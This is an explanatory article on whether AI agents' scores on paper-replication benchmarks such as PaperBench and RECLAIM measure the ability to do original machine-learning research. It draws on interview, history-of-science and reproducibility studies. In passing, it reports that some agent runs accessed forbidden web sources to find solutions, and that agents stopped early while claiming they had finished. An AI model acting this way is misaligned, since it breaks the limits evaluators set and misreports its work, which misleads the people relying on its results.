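# Does reproducing published machine-learning results measure the ability to do original research?

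## What a replication test asks for, and what original research asks for

AI agents are language models with tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web over many steps. Several research groups now test these agents by giving them a published machine-learning paper and asking them to reproduce its results. The task is either rerunning, where the agent runs the paper's released code, or replication, where it rebuilds the experiments from the paper's text without that code. Original research means choosing a question, proposing an answer not yet known, testing it and judging what the result shows. Forecasters predicting when AI systems will do AI research have few direct measurements of that ability, so they use replication scores as evidence. Researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

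The disagreement matters in practice because companies use replication scores in safety decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions for each. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) offered their replication test, *PaperBench*, as a measure for all three frameworks: model autonomy in OpenAI's, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's. They also take a high score as a sign of some capacity for open-ended research. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025), OpenAI listed PaperBench among four tests of AI self-improvement. It used the four tests to conclude that the model had not reached the "High" threshold, which it defines as the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. Because that threshold describes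 an engineer, treating the same score as evidence about researchers requires a further inference.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. A replication test presented as a measure of research ability lacks construct validity if an agent can score well on it without being able to do research. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on the work we care about. A replication test might have predictive validity even if replication is a different skill from research, provided that the agents that replicate well are also the ones that do good research. Checks on a benchmark's validity can disagree, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds for structural and predictive tests of economic benchmarks for AI.

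### The stages of a machine-learning project

One of the papers in PaperBench is *What Will My Model Forget?* by Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren. When engineers update a language model to correct its errors, the model often starts to fail on examples that it used to get right, and the paper proposes ways to forecast which ones. Jin and Ren first had to decide that this question was worth a project. Then they had to think of forecasting methods and design experiments to test them. After that, they had to write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Real projects repeat these stages many times and in no strict order, but the stages are distinct enough that we can ask who does each one in a replication test.

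| Stage | What the work consists of | Who does it in a replication test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding which question is worth working on | The paper's authors |
| Forming a hypothesis | Proposing a method or explanation to try | The paper's authors |
| Designing experiments | Choosing data, comparisons and measures | The paper's authors; the agent fills gaps |
| Implementing | Writing and debugging the code | The agent |
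| Running | Launching jobs, watching them, repairing failures | The agent |
| Interpreting | Judging what the results show | Mostly the paper's authors; the agent checks its numbers against theirs |
| Deciding what to do next | Continuing, changing course or stopping | The agent, but only within its own attempt |

A replication test covers all of implementation, which consists of writing, debugging and running the code. It doesn't cover problem choice or ideation (producing hypotheses or methods to try).

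Replication requires some experimental design. Papers leave out details, such as a training setting or a data preparation step, that the agent must decide for itself. It also has to decide which experiments to rebuild first when time is short. Replication requires some interpretation too, but the published results help. If the agent's model reaches 60% accuracy and the paper reports 79%, the gap shows that something has gone wrong, and the agent can look for the fault. Jin and Ren had no such number, so when a result looked odd, they had to work out whether it came from a bug or was a real finding.

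### How PaperBench works

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. Starace and colleagues drew its papers from the Spotlight and Oral papers of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which the conference had selected for special presentation. They excluded theory papers, papers whose experiments needed several machines, human annotators or closed models, and papers with too little detail to replicate from scratch. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The resulting 20 papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods. Because of this selection, they are easier to replicate from their text than an average paper.

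The agent receives the paper, a set of instructions and an addendum. To deal with details the paper leaves unclear, the addendum gives clarifications from the paper's original authors and marks the parts that the agent may ignore. This affects what the score means, because the agent may be given an answer that a replicator outside the test would have to request from the authors. In the 2025 experiments each agent also had internet access, a single graphics processor (an Nvidia A10), paid access to OpenAI's models for experiments that needed them, and up to 12 hours.

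The agent may not look at the authors' code or at anyone else's replication of the paper. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden web addresses, found 10 runs that had used them, and gave those runs a score of zero. The agent also never sees the grading rubric, so it must infer from the paper which results matter.

The agent submits a folder of code with a script that regenerates the results. The evaluators copy the folder to a clean machine and run the script. This step separates numbers the code produces from numbers the agent wrote directly into a file. A language model then grades the submission against the rubric.

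Each rubric is a tree. At its root stands the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper, below it come the main contributions, and the branches divide further until they reach requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Two engineers drafted each tree and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. Across the 20 papers there are 8,316 such end points, or leaves, of three kinds. The examples that Starace and colleagues print all concern methods for forecasting what a model will forget:

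- A *Code Development* leaf requires that the source code appear to contain a correct implementation of something. One such leaf requires code that generates a certain language model's predictions on a test set and grades them, in order to build the data on which the forecasting methods train.
- An *Execution* leaf requires that a particular step took place when the script ran. In the example, the script has to have evaluated one version of a forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and training setup in one of the paper's tables, and recorded the scores.
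- A *Result Match* leaf requires that the output agree with a finding. Here the recorded scores must show that forecasts get worse, on average, when one removes from the method a term for how often examples are forgotten in general.

Result Match leaves alone would be enough to define a replication. The other two kinds, Code Development and Execution, give an agent partial credit for progress toward matching the results. There are 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and only 566 Result Match leaves, but the weights in the tree determine how much each kind contributes.

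The score builds up from the leaves. Each leaf counts 1 if the judge finds the requirement met and 0 if not. Every node also carries a weight for its importance relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

S(parent) = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The same calculation repeats up to the root, which gives the replication score for that paper. The main figure is the average of these scores over all papers. Suppose a small rubric has a branch for the method with weight 2 and a branch for the results with weight 1, and an agent satisfies three of the four equally weighted leaves under the method and none under the results. The agent scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%, without reproducing any of the paper's numbers.

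### The results of 2025

In the main experiment by Starace and colleagues in 2025, the best agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. Scores were low partly because most models stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and prompted for one small step at a time, o1 rose to 24.4% while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%, so the scores depend a good deal on the software around the model.

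Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development requirements, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match, so nearly all of its 21.0% average score came from code that a judge had read and found correct. The judge agreed with human graders least on Code Development. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 on those requirements and 0.83 overall.

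For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Each worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly rose after that, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Even the humans scored only 8.9% on Result Match. A perfect score is therefore far above what a capable person manages in a working week on one graphics processor.

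### Scores in 2026

Of the two tasks, agents caught up on rerunning first. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can recover a paper's results from the authors' code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and its maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

The newest replication scores on PaperBench come from a developer's own table. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores don't measure the same thing as the 21.0%, because Qwen used Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that drops Execution and Result Match, so the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. The 2025 score to compare them with is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, though the judge then was OpenAI's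 o3-mini and Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6.

The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, and a change of judge seems unlikely to account for all of it. It is hard to say how much of the rise would carry over to the full test, because Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's Code-Dev scores and its full scores. Their fitted line would predict a full score of about 47% from a Code-Dev score of 93%, but it was based on one model's results in 2025 and isn't reliable so far beyond them. Contamination is also a concern, because the papers date from 2024 and almost all of their authors have put code online, so a model trained since then may have seen the solutions. Starace and colleagues thought their own results were mostly safe from this but warned that later models' results might not be.

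OpenAI's December 2025 system card reports results on the fuller version of the test, which includes running the code, for ten of the 20 papers. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on it than any previous OpenAI model.

Agents look much less capable in a test on newer papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and sorted them by what their authors had released. For each paper, it fixed one target result in advance, from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim. For example, one paper on tuning image-and-text models reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent is given that figure and has to reproduce it, within a tolerance, by working out the configuration and running the experiment itself. Each run is graded from 0 to 10, and the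 headline rate counts only runs that score 8 or more.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, the best rate for that group. When the trained model was missing and the agent had to train its own, the best rate was 27%. When there was no code and the agent had to rebuild the method from the text, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best at 15%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12%. Only this last group is replication in the strict sense, and every agent did worst on it.

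Salunkhe and colleagues tested only two other models, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent once per paper. The no-code group has 33 papers, so 15% is five papers and 12% is four. DeepSeek's drop from the first group to the last is too large to put down to chance (a two-proportion test gives z = 2.7), but the drop from 41% to 27% is not (z = 1.2). RECLAIM is therefore good evidence that missing code makes the task harder for agents of this class, but we can't infer much from it about the best agents of autumn 2026.

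Not every miss is the agent's fault. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human replication for comparison, so they could not tell whether error or ordinary variation between runs caused these misses. Human replicators also miss often. Salunkhe and colleagues cite work published in 2019 in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

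The failures in the other runs help explain how one test can give 93% and another 15%. The most common mistake, in 63 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Compute was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used on average 29% of the available processor time. Code written this way may look right to a judge who only reads it, and could earn most of the credit under Code-Dev. RECLAIM counts it as a success only if it reproduces the paper's number. The tests also differ in the models used, the age of the papers and the help from authors, and no one has run the same agents on both tests to show how much each difference contributes.

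The gap between partial and full success also appears with the strongest models. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) extends the format to 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, where the agent has to operate specialist simulation software. The ten agents tested, which ran on models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged between 27.53% and 59.08%. The best agent passed the 90% mark that counts as full reproduction on only 13 tasks, and no agent passed it on 71. The percentages do not transfer to PaperBench because these are not machine-learning papers, but they come from current models and, as in the full PaperBench, every submission is rerun from a clean start.

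Developers also use tests with no published result to reproduce. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), OpenAI describes one in which the agent has a working program for training a small language model and must make it reach a target score as quickly as possible. OpenAI chooses the problem and the measure of success, but the agent has to think of changes to try, decide which experiments would separate good changes from bad ones, and judge from the results whether to go on. In a replication test, the original researchers have already done most of this.

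## The case that replication only carries out someone else's plan

Researchers who distrust replication scores point out that the original authors have already done much of the work. They think a high score shows that an agent is a good research engineer, but is weak evidence that it could have produced the original paper.

### What one paper settles in advance

The argument is easier to judge using a real paper. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) study what a language model forgets when an engineer corrects one of its mistakes by training it briefly on the right answer. In one case, a model had correctly classified two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates, but classified them as different after it learned the answer to a question about public relations.

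The usual remedy is to mix random old examples into the training. Other groups had tried adding new components to the model or altering the training updates. Jin and Ren asked whether they could forecast which old examples the model would get wrong after a given correction, so that the engineer could replay just those. They turned this question into a task with a right answer. A forecaster receives a correction xᵢ and an old example xⱼ, and predicts 1 if the corrected model will get xⱼ wrong and 0 if it won't. It isn't allowed to run the corrected model on every old example, because Jin and Ren wanted to avoid that computation.

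Finding a good forecaster took several steps, at least as they tell it. They looked at the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next word, and noticed that when a correction shifts the logits on xᵢ, part of the shift carries over to xⱼ. From existing theory they derived how large the carried-over part should be. Computing it exactly was far too expensive when the correction changed the whole model, so they replaced the expensive term with a similarity K that a trained network estimates:

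new logits(xⱼ) ≈ old logits(xⱼ) + K(xⱼ, xᵢ) × [new logits(xᵢ) − old logits(xᵢ)]

This worked on a model called BART0 and failed on another, FLAN-T5. So they tried a classifier that skips the logits and goes straight to a probability:

P(model forgets xⱼ) = σ(h(xⱼ)·h(xᵢ) + bⱼ)

Here h turns an example into a list of numbers, the product of the two lists measures how closely the examples are related, bⱼ reflects how often the model forgets xⱼ regardless of the correction, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier gave the best forecasts in six of seven settings. After a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its accuracy on old examples without replay, 5.8% when it replayed random examples and 1.6% when it replayed examples the classifier picked.

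A replicator doesn't have to go down any of these paths. Both formulas are in the paper, and so are most of the other decisions that the project required:

| Decision | What the paper settles |
|---|---|
| Question | Which old examples will a correction make the model forget? |
| Form of the answer | A yes or no for each pair of correction and old example |
| Methods | Two trained forecasters, with formulas and step-by-step procedures |
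| Models | BART0 (400 million parameters) and FLAN-T5 (780 million and 3 billion) |
| Data | 100 old examples from each of 36 tasks; corrections from tasks outside the model's training |
| Baselines (methods to compare against) | Forecasting from past frequency alone; replaying random examples; two replay methods by other groups |
| Measures | F1 for the forecasts; share of corrections that hold; accuracy lost on old examples |
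| Settings | Learning rate and number of training steps for each way of updating the model |
| Ablation (removing a part to see what it contributes) | The classifier without bⱼ |
| Outcome | Which methods work, on which models, and by how much |

Some of these seemingly clerical entries record judgments that a researcher could easily get wrong. Jin and Ren took BART0's corrections from the test portion of a public collection of tasks. FLAN-T5's developers had trained it on that portion too, so Jin and Ren used a different set of exam questions for that model. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, mattered even more, and a replicator copies the right one from the paper. In one FLAN-T5 setting, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 82.6% of a series of corrections held and the model lost 3.3% of its accuracy on old examples. At ten times that rate, only 50.7% held and the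 model lost 24.9%.

PaperBench leaves the agent even fewer decisions. Starace and colleagues tell it to ignore experiments that appear only in an appendix, and to keep working until it has reproduced all the core contributions or run out of time. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide when to stop, which for a researcher means judging whether the evidence is good enough to publish. Its numbers need only match the original paper's general trends, within a reasonable margin.

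The rubric for this paper has 921 leaves, of which 872 are for Code Development, 28 for Execution and 21 for Result Match. None of them can credit the agent for a good question, and doing so would make no sense because the agent didn't choose the question.

### What it is worth to know that the method works

The last row of the table may be the most valuable. Two invented examples, with illustrative numbers, show why.

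The first is about search. Suppose that ten methods might solve a problem, that exactly one of them does, and that building and testing a method takes three days. A researcher with no idea which one works tries them in random order. The working method is equally likely to come first, second or tenth, so the expected number of attempts is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5

and the expected time is 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 days. A replicator reads in the paper which method works, builds that one and finishes in 3 days. The other 13.5 days went on finding out what to build, and no replication test includes them.

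Good researchers narrow their search using what is usually called research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at judging what results mean. A researcher who can narrow the ten candidates to two that include the right one expects to try 1.5 of them. That takes 4.5 days, 12 fewer than a random search. A replication test can't measure research taste here, since someone with excellent taste and someone with none would both take 3 days.

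The example is generous to the researcher in assuming that a list of ten exists and that one of the ten works. But it also suggests that fast implementation can, within limits, substitute for knowing where to look. All 16.5 days are spent on implementation, so an agent with no taste that builds and tests methods ten times faster would expect to finish the search in 1.65 days, well ahead of the human with good taste. The agent would still need someone to supply the list, and experiments that run for days on a fixed set of processors wouldn't speed up tenfold just because the code was ready sooner.

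The second example is about results that look wrong. Suppose that a researcher tests an idea and the first result is negative. If the idea is wrong, the result is always negative. If the idea is right, the result is still negative 40% of the time, because the code has a bug. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the idea is right after such a result:

P(right | negative) = 0.4 × P(right) / [0.4 × P(right) + 1 × P(wrong)]

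A replicator has good reason to trust the published method. Suppose they start with a 95% probability that it works, compared with 10% for an untried idea.

- Replication: 0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.43 ≈ 88%
- Original research: 0.4 × 0.10 / (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 4%

The replicator should look for the bug. If each new attempt also has a 40% chance of a bug, the next one will succeed with probability 0.88 × 0.6, or about 53%. The replicator's confidence would fall below one half only after four failures in a row.

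The researcher has a much harder decision after a failed attempt. Trying the same idea again has only about a 2.6% chance of success, while a new idea with the same initial 10% chance of being right has a 0.10 × 0.6, or 6%, chance. Moving on seems better for the next attempt, but a researcher who always moves on after one failure discards 40% of the ideas that were right. How long to persist depends on how promising the idea was, how reliable the code is and what else there is to try, and nobody can look any of these up.

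When Jin and Ren updated the whole of the smaller FLAN-T5 model, their logit method scored an F1 of 40.9 out of 100, below the 48.4 of a simple baseline that looks only at past frequency. On BART0, the same method had beaten that baseline by 57.2 to 55.8. The low score could have come from a bug in the FLAN-T5 code, but they concluded that the simplified formula was probably too crude for that model, and left it to later work to find out why the two models differed. A replicator who gets 41 can see that it matches the paper and go on to the next experiment.

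The published numbers also help locate a fault. The paper reports F1 scores for five forecasting methods in seven settings, 35 in all. If an agent's frequency baseline matches the published scores and its classifier doesn't, the fault is probably in the classifier rather than the data. Agents don't always use the numbers this way, as the unchecked code in RECLAIM showed.

Debugging a replication is therefore a different task from debugging original research. The replicator looks for a fault that almost certainly exists, and can recognise success when the numbers agree. The researcher has to decide whether there is a fault at all, and must also worry about bugs that make a wrong idea look right. The example leaves out bugs of this second kind, which comparison with a published result would often expose.

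The size of the contrast depends on the 95% figure. Edward Raff succeeded with only 64% of the papers he tried to replicate. He may have been at fault in some of the failures, so the share of sound papers could be higher. But a replicator who started out 64% confident that a paper was sound would be only 41% confident after one negative result, and would have to think seriously about giving up. PaperBench's selection of papers makes that situation rarer.

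### Finding the problem as the harder part

Recent work on testing AI agents contains closely related arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions of unpublished papers. They object to relying on tasks that a program can score, arguing that an agent can't "hill-climb" its way to a set of hypotheses worth testing, or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question. Hill-climbing means making one small change after another and keeping those that raise a score.

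Their main target is tests in which the agent tries to improve its score on a fixed metric, whereas PaperBench agents never see their score. Still, they put CORE-Bench, which tests rerunning, in the same group. Replication is like the other tests in that group because somebody else decides what counts as success before the agent starts.

Jaffe and Sherburn, who both co-wrote PaperBench, have since drawn a similar distinction. In *TasteVal* (2026), they divide the abilities behind AI research into implementation and research taste. They consider implementation well covered by existing engineering tests, and complain that tests of whole projects "entangle" the two, so that a score doesn't reveal which ability produced it. The original PaperBench paper is also modest in places. Its abstract presents the benchmark as a way to understand agents' engineering capabilities, and its conclusion says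 that the benchmark doesn't capture every aspect of real research.

The belief that choosing the problem matters most is much older than these tests. Its best-known statement among scientists is a talk that Richard Hamming, a mathematician retired from Bell Labs, gave in March 1986. In the published transcript, *You and Your Research*, Hamming (2008) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions, and part of his answer was their choice of problem. Newport, in a summary of the talk with the same title, quotes him as saying that someone who doesn't work on an important problem is unlikely to do important work. Hamming thought that average scientists spend almost all their time on problems they don't expect to matter. If that is right, good choices of problem are rarer than skilled execution. But Hamming was generalising from some forty years among scientists, and he had no measurements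 of how much of their success came from their choice of problem.

Psychologists have tried to measure problem finding, though in art. In the 1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students about an hour to compose and draw a picture. Some settled on a composition quickly and spent the rest of the time drawing it. Others spent most of the hour deciding what to draw, and a few were still rearranging the composition after 50 minutes. Judges who didn't know who had drawn the pictures rated the slow deciders' work as more creative, according to HKU's *Problem finding in art*. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* credits the book that came out of this work, *The Creative Vision* (1976), with the first description of problem finding as a form of creativity.

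The researchers followed up on the students five years after graduation. HKU says they traced all 31 and found that about half had given up art. It also says the successful ones were those who had spent their hour on finding the problem. Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting* puts the number traced at 27 and reports that eight of the 11 students who ranked lowest on problem finding had quit. HKU adds that a researcher named Moore found a similar pattern among middle-school writers in 1985.

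This is suggestive but thin evidence about machine learning. The group was small, the retellings differ on a basic number, and students who cared more about art might both deliberate longer and stay in the profession. The students could also presumably all draw, and when everyone in a group can execute well, differences in execution can't explain much about who succeeds. The same could be true of AI agents once most of them replicate papers reliably, but that wouldn't show that execution was unimportant when some of them still couldn't.

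### Leaving out a stage and lacking the skill for it

The inventory and the two examples show that a replication test leaves out large parts of research, but not that an agent which passes the test would fail at those parts. Most people who pass a driving test in daylight can also drive at night, though the test doesn't cover it. Showing that agents lack the omitted skills would require testing those skills.

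There are also reasons to think that the skills overlap. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *The Hamming Question*, Hamming says that he and his colleagues didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. He says that what makes a problem important is "that you have a reasonable attack", and not merely that solving it would have great consequences. Knowing whether an attack is reasonable takes technical knowledge, and building other people's methods is one way to get it. On Hamming's account, then, the ability to choose problems depends partly on the kind of ability that replication exercises.

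Carrying out someone else's plan also takes some judgment. Jin and Ren describe their frequency baseline as predicting that the model will forget an old example if it has often forgotten that example after earlier corrections. But the formula they print counts how many old examples a single correction makes the model forget. A replicator who codes the formula literally gets a baseline that doesn't make the prediction they describe. To notice the error, the replicator has to understand what the baseline is for and why the paper needs it, which is part of what a researcher understands when designing such a comparison.

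The argument is therefore strongest against the claim that replication tests measure the ability to do original research, and much weaker against the claim that they predict it. Agents that replicate well might also choose good questions and read ambiguous results correctly, and listing what a paper supplies cannot rule that out.

The inventory also counts decisions rather than hours. The paper doesn't record how long Jin and Ren spent choosing their question or writing the code, and either may have taken much longer than the other. If implementation is most of the labour in a typical project, an agent that can only implement could still take over most of the work. Epoch AI, a research institute, has interviewed AI researchers about how their work is divided among tasks.

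## The case that implementing and debugging are most of the work

People who give replication scores more weight can argue that implementing and debugging take up most of a researcher's working hours, so an agent that can do both can do much of the job. They can also argue that a published paper leaves out so much that nobody can rebuild its experiments without making their own judgments.

### How AI researchers spend their time

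*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on Epoch AI's hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source models. Two of the eight were graduate students, and two mainly managed other people. Owen asked them to describe a typical day and grouped their answers into tasks.

| Stage | Task | What participants said about the time it takes |
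|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: ideas, research direction | Little dedicated time, though the whole project depends on it |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: experiment plans, priorities | No estimate |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: a first working version | Often long; one spent at least a month on variants of one component |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: making code faster or able to run at scale | No estimate; one called it far more involved than quick experiments |
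| Designing experiments | Debugging | About 70% of coding time, on one participant's broad definition |
| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Part of one participant's time; those with small experiments barely mentioned it |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Labour-intensive |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean | No estimate |

All eight researchers Owen spoke to described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, although the senior ones did less of both as they moved into management. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested to Owen that these take little time. Most also mentioned reading other people's work and talking to colleagues. Nobody gave a full breakdown of their hours.

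The 70% figure is debugging's share of coding time, not of all working time, and the participant counted everything after the code first fails to work as debugging. If coding filled half the week, debugging in this sense would take 35% of the week.

Owen then described two engineering tests that were too hard for the AI systems of the time. In one, the agent has to replace a working language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that relates each word to only some of the others. It then has to retrain the model briefly and measure its performance. In the other, the agent has to find a bug in code that runs several operations at once on a graphics processor.

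Six of the eight participants predicted that AI able to do such tasks would significantly automate their work. Five thought so when considering the attention test alone. One of them, who had spent that month building variants of sparse attention, said such a model would automate 60% of their time. The other three thought it would save little time, and one of these estimated hours or days in a project of several months. Owen concluded from the participants' descriptions that agents able to solve the tests might take over half of current working hours.

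The attention test resembles a small replication, since the agent has to build a method somebody else chose and measure the result. If the six were right, an agent that replicated papers reliably could do the work that fills much of an AI researcher's week. But the six were imagining AI that could do this kind of task in general, and an agent might pass one test because its training data contained something similar. Several participants wanted tests on many different codebases for reasons like this.

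Two participants doubted that passing either test would mean much, because research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks. One of them pointed out that with the worst bugs, the code runs without an error message but produces mathematically wrong results, and nothing indicates where to look. The same participant argued that in new work researchers have to write the code themselves, because writing it reveals all the decisions the experiment requires. This is a reason to doubt that handing implementation to an agent would save much time, but it also supports replication tests, because it means that implementation includes some of the thinking that people usually credit to research.

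Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative. They come from eight people whom Epoch AI found through publications, professional contacts and referrals. He suggests measuring researchers' time directly, for instance by recording their screens.

AI tools have also changed the job since 2024. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but decide themselves which results to trust. A survey of researchers' hours today might therefore find much less time spent on implementation than Owen did. That wouldn't show that research needs less implementation, because agents could be doing the rest.

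METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about the extra value people create with AI, which differs from the hours each task takes. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data dashboard that could have taken a long time to build by hand, but that the researcher might never have thought worth the effort. In a post that February, METR (2026) said it planned to combine questionnaires with time-use work, which would come closer to what Owen recommended.

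Figures for ordinary software developers are a reason for caution about the word "most". DX's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays* reports that developers spend 11% of their week coding and 9% debugging, compared with 12% on communication and meetings. This is weak evidence here, because DX sells tools for studying developers' productivity and its figures don't cover AI researchers as a group. Still, people who say that coding takes all their time may be describing how the week feels. The interviews support the more modest claim that implementing and debugging are a large part of AI research and may take half or more of some researchers' hours. One of Owen's participants warned that, even then, the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

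### Building a laser from its description

Under the argument from labour, a replicator still follows someone else's plan. The second argument is that a paper may not contain a complete plan.

A paper is underspecified when it leaves out details that a replicator must supply. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) rebuilt a well-known system that learns to play video games. They observe that papers about complex systems can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution.

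The classic study of this problem is about lasers. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had managed more than about half an atmosphere. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist of science Harry Collins traced how other laboratories learned to build one. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

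None of the scientists he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published on it. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Even then the first attempt often failed, and they had to call or visit again. Yet someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

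In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins described one of the missing details. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, which someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they built one too.

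Instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One laboratory tried to make them this way and could not. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and a third built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

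Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or have not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Not everything missing from the laser papers was tacit in this sense. The laboratories competed with one another, and some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But even the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them, and couldn't have written down everything that mattered.

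The comparison with laser building is limited, because almost everything that affects a machine-learning result is in the code, the data and the software versions, even if the paper leaves it out. Most of the missing knowledge could be written down in the paper but hasn't been. A replicator who isn't allowed to see the code is in a similar position to the British laboratories before their visits, but one who can see it may find the missing setting in minutes. Language models have also trained on a lot of public code, and may have picked up some of the habits that a newcomer would learn from colleagues.

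Most replicators today can look at the original code. While building RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to check a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers, and it could fully verify 687 of them. Of these, 33% came with code, data and trained models, another 44% had code and data but no trained models, and 13% had no code. But even recent papers omit useful facts. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their 100 selected experiments would take, and the paper gave the figure directly for only 20.

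### One man's attempts at 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) offers the best evidence of how often a capable reader can reproduce a machine-learning paper's results from the paper alone. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to implement methods from 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, mostly for a software library he maintains. He wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

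His experience resembles what Collins found. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He went on to reproduce 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He didn't contact the authors for the other 205 papers, and by subtraction he reproduced 139 of those, or 68%.

| Contact with authors | Papers | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
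| Nobody replied | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| No contact | 205 | 139 | 68% |

If Raff mostly wrote when he was stuck, the table suggests that a paper is often enough by itself, but that a replicator who gets stuck rarely succeeds without help. The replies may not account for the whole gap between 85% and 4%. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. But a gap that large is hard to explain by motivation alone.

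Raff didn't record why each failed attempt failed. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, derivations that authors left to the reader, and missing settings that looked minor but made a big difference. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. His records of the papers' features fit this account. He was more likely to reproduce papers that stated their settings and papers with more tables, perhaps because tables give exact numbers to aim for. The strongest predictor was how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method and only bugs remained. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading.

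In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff estimated how long his successful reproductions had taken. He could date the beginning and end of 90 of them. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, so a minority of very long efforts account for much of the total. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off. These figures count calendar days, during which Raff also did other things, so they don't show how many hours he worked.

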